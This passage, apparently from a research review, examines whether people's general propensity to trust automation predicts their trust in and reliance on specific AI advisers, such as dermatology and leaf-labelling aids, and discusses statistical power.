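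Another narrowly worded scale concerns complacency, the tendency to stop checking on a machine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) tested one set of items about monitoring machines and another about using them to reduce workload. Only the monitoring items were significantly related to complacency (−0.42), and adding them to propensity to trust and other traits improved the prediction. But the study measured hypothetical complacency, so it does not show how well the items predict what people do with a real machine.

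If a researcher keeps making the items on a propensity scale more specific, the items will eventually be about the system that people are about to use. The items may then predict trust in that system very well, but only because they already measure it. The scale would no longer measure a more general tendency to trust, which is what makes it useful.

### Attitudes that people may not be able to report

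All of these scales assume that people know how inclined they are to trust machines. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, also measured attitudes that people may not be aware of holding. These attitudes are not the same as implicit trust. They used an association test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when machines share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones presumably associates machines with something good.

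Merritt and colleagues conclude that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need both kinds of measure to find out. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, provides some evidence that the two differ. The study measured both kinds of attitude towards robots in 53 people and found a weak negative relationship. In a sample that small, a weak correlation could easily be due to chance, but a strong positive one would probably have shown up.

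Unconscious attitudes might also help explain why some participants in the leaf experiment consistently followed more wrong labels than others, a difference their propensity scores did not account for. The questionnaire may have missed part of their disposition to trust, or they may have been less attentive or worse at comparing leaves. An association test would have helped to separate these possibilities.

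### Dermatologists who trust technology

Few studies have related propensity to both reported trust and behaviour. *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance* (Küper and Krämer, 2024) did so with 250 people who assigned works of art to periods with advice from an AI. Propensity to trust predicted how much people trusted the AI, and trust affected how much they relied on it. People also trusted the AI more if they liked engaging with technology or felt in control of it.

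Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years in the field. The dermatologists rated each of 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right about 19 of the lesions. The dermatologists did not find out which ones until the end.

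Propensity to trust again predicted reported trust, and reported trust predicted reliance. Liking technology and feeling in control of it no longer made a measurable difference. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, perhaps because they had more expertise.

Dermatologists with a higher propensity to trust followed more of the AI's good advice and more of its bad advice. Each extra point on the five-point propensity scale was associated, through trust, with a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of their mistakes they corrected when the AI was right. It was also associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of correct answers they gave up when the AI was wrong. The difference seems to be in their willingness to follow advice rather than in their ability to judge it. These results do not support the link Lee and See had drawn between high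 propensity and a better sense of when to trust automation.

Together, the two effects barely changed accuracy. On average, each dermatologist had about six chances to correct a mistake and between two and three chances to be misled. An extra point of propensity would therefore have gained them about 0.16 correct answers and lost them about 0.08, a net gain of less than 0.1 correct answers across 24 lesions. A researcher who looked only at the dermatologists' final accuracy would almost certainly conclude that propensity had no effect.

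Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often people switched to correct advice and 21% of the variation in how often they resisted wrong advice. Their test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The published percentages match the correlations (0.24 and 0.21 in size) instead of their squares, so they are probably a mistake. The correlation of 0.24 is close to the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found between reported trust and behaviour in the student task.

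Another weakness is that the researchers appear to have measured propensity after the task, in the same set of questionnaires as trust. Someone impressed by the AI might therefore have agreed more readily that "Technology is reliable", an item from the propensity scale. Part of the link between propensity and trust could then come from trust in the AI raising propensity scores.

Ventura and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of lay users and skin lesions by measuring propensity before they introduced the AI. Of the five background characteristics they tested, including knowledge of AI and of skin cancer, only propensity predicted scores on the final trust questionnaire. It also predicted trust ratings for single predictions. Participants did not get feedback on the cases either, so experience was unlikely to replace their initial expectations.

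Küper and colleagues found that reported trust fully accounted for the link between propensity and reliance. But *Trust, trustworthiness, and trust propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007), which combined 132 workplace samples on trust between people, found that propensity still helped to predict behaviour after accounting for trust. For example, a trusting person may delegate more out of habit, without thinking more highly of the colleague. Nobody knows whether the same applies to machines, and Küper and colleagues' sample of 223 dermatologists may have been too small to reveal a small direct effect of propensity on reliance.

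These are the results so far:

| Study | People | Did propensity predict reported trust? | Did propensity predict behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessup and colleagues | 55 | Yes, with the reworded scale | Yes, with the reworded scale |
| Scholz and colleagues | 669 | Yes | Yes, in an imagined money game |
| Küper and Krämer | 250 | Yes | Through trust |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 | Yes | Through trust, for both right and wrong advice |
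| Ventura and colleagues | 418 | Yes | Not measured |
| Transport study | 40 | Yes | No clear effect |
| Leaf experiment | 33 | Not tested | No clear effect |

Propensity to trust is probably not the largest influence on trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) found an average correlation of 0.16 between trust and characteristics of the person, compared with 0.41 for characteristics of the machine. The 0.16 covers other personal characteristics as well as propensity, so the correlation for propensity alone could be higher.

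### Why the transport study and the leaf experiment differ

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Both measured behaviour, and neither found a clear effect of propensity on it. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* also reports that propensity predicted answers to a trust questionnaire, but the leaf experiment had no such questionnaire.

The main behavioural outcome in the leaf experiment was also the quality of people's decisions, and a trusting person has no obvious reason to be better at judging labels. If trusting people followed both correct and wrong labels 10 percentage points more often, they would follow 2 more of the 20 correct labels and 0.7 more of the 7 wrong ones. Undertrust would fall by 7.4 percentage points and overtrust would rise by 2.6, so appropriate trust would rise by only 4.8. If half the labels had been wrong, appropriate trust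 would not have changed.

The feedback on every leaf probably weakened any effect further by making people's expectations more alike. With images, the examples also helped people make good decisions almost every time, whatever their disposition, so there was little variation for propensity to explain.

In the transport study, by contrast, the similarity between the two questionnaires may have helped propensity scores predict trust scores. Propensity and trust items often differ only in their subject. The Jian trust scale includes "The system is deceptive", and a propensity scale includes "Automation is deceptive". Scholz and colleagues collected statements for their propensity scale from existing scales, and 14 of the 25 about automation were designed to measure trust as an attitude, not propensity. People who habitually choose high numbers, or who want to seem consistent, will also tend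 to give similar answers on both questionnaires, but neither these habits nor the similar wording would make them follow more advice.

Even without these complications, propensity to trust should have a smaller effect on behaviour than on reported trust. If propensity affects behaviour only through trust, its correlation with behaviour is its correlation with trust multiplied by the correlation between trust and behaviour. Suppose propensity correlates at 0.5 with reported trust. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with behaviour in the student task, so propensity would correlate at only 0.125 with behaviour.

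Small experiments can rarely detect a correlation of that size. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that they would get a statistically significant result four times in five if the effect were real. For *n* people, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is approximately:

*r* = tanh(2.80 ÷ √(*n* − 3))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on most scientific calculators, and 2.80 combines the usual significance threshold (1.96) with the margin needed for 80% power (0.84). The formula gives 0.47 for the 33 people in the leaf experiment and 0.43 for the 40 in the transport study. Weaker correlations are easy to miss:

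| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 33 people | Chance of detecting it with 40 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 92% | 29 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 34% | 124 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 12% | 500 |

On these assumptions, an experiment with 40 people would usually find that propensity predicts reported trust but fail to find that it predicts behaviour, even though both effects are real. The transport study shows this pattern. The actual analyses were more complicated than a simple correlation, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

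The transport study therefore doesn't establish that propensity to trust affects only what people say, and the same applies to explanations.

The same caution applies to the leaf experiment. Yang and colleagues describe the effects of propensity as "inconclusive" in their results, but say in their conclusion that users' backgrounds had a weak effect. The first description is more accurate, because with only 33 participants, even a measured correlation of zero would not have ruled out a relationship as strong as the one between reported trust and behaviour in the student task.
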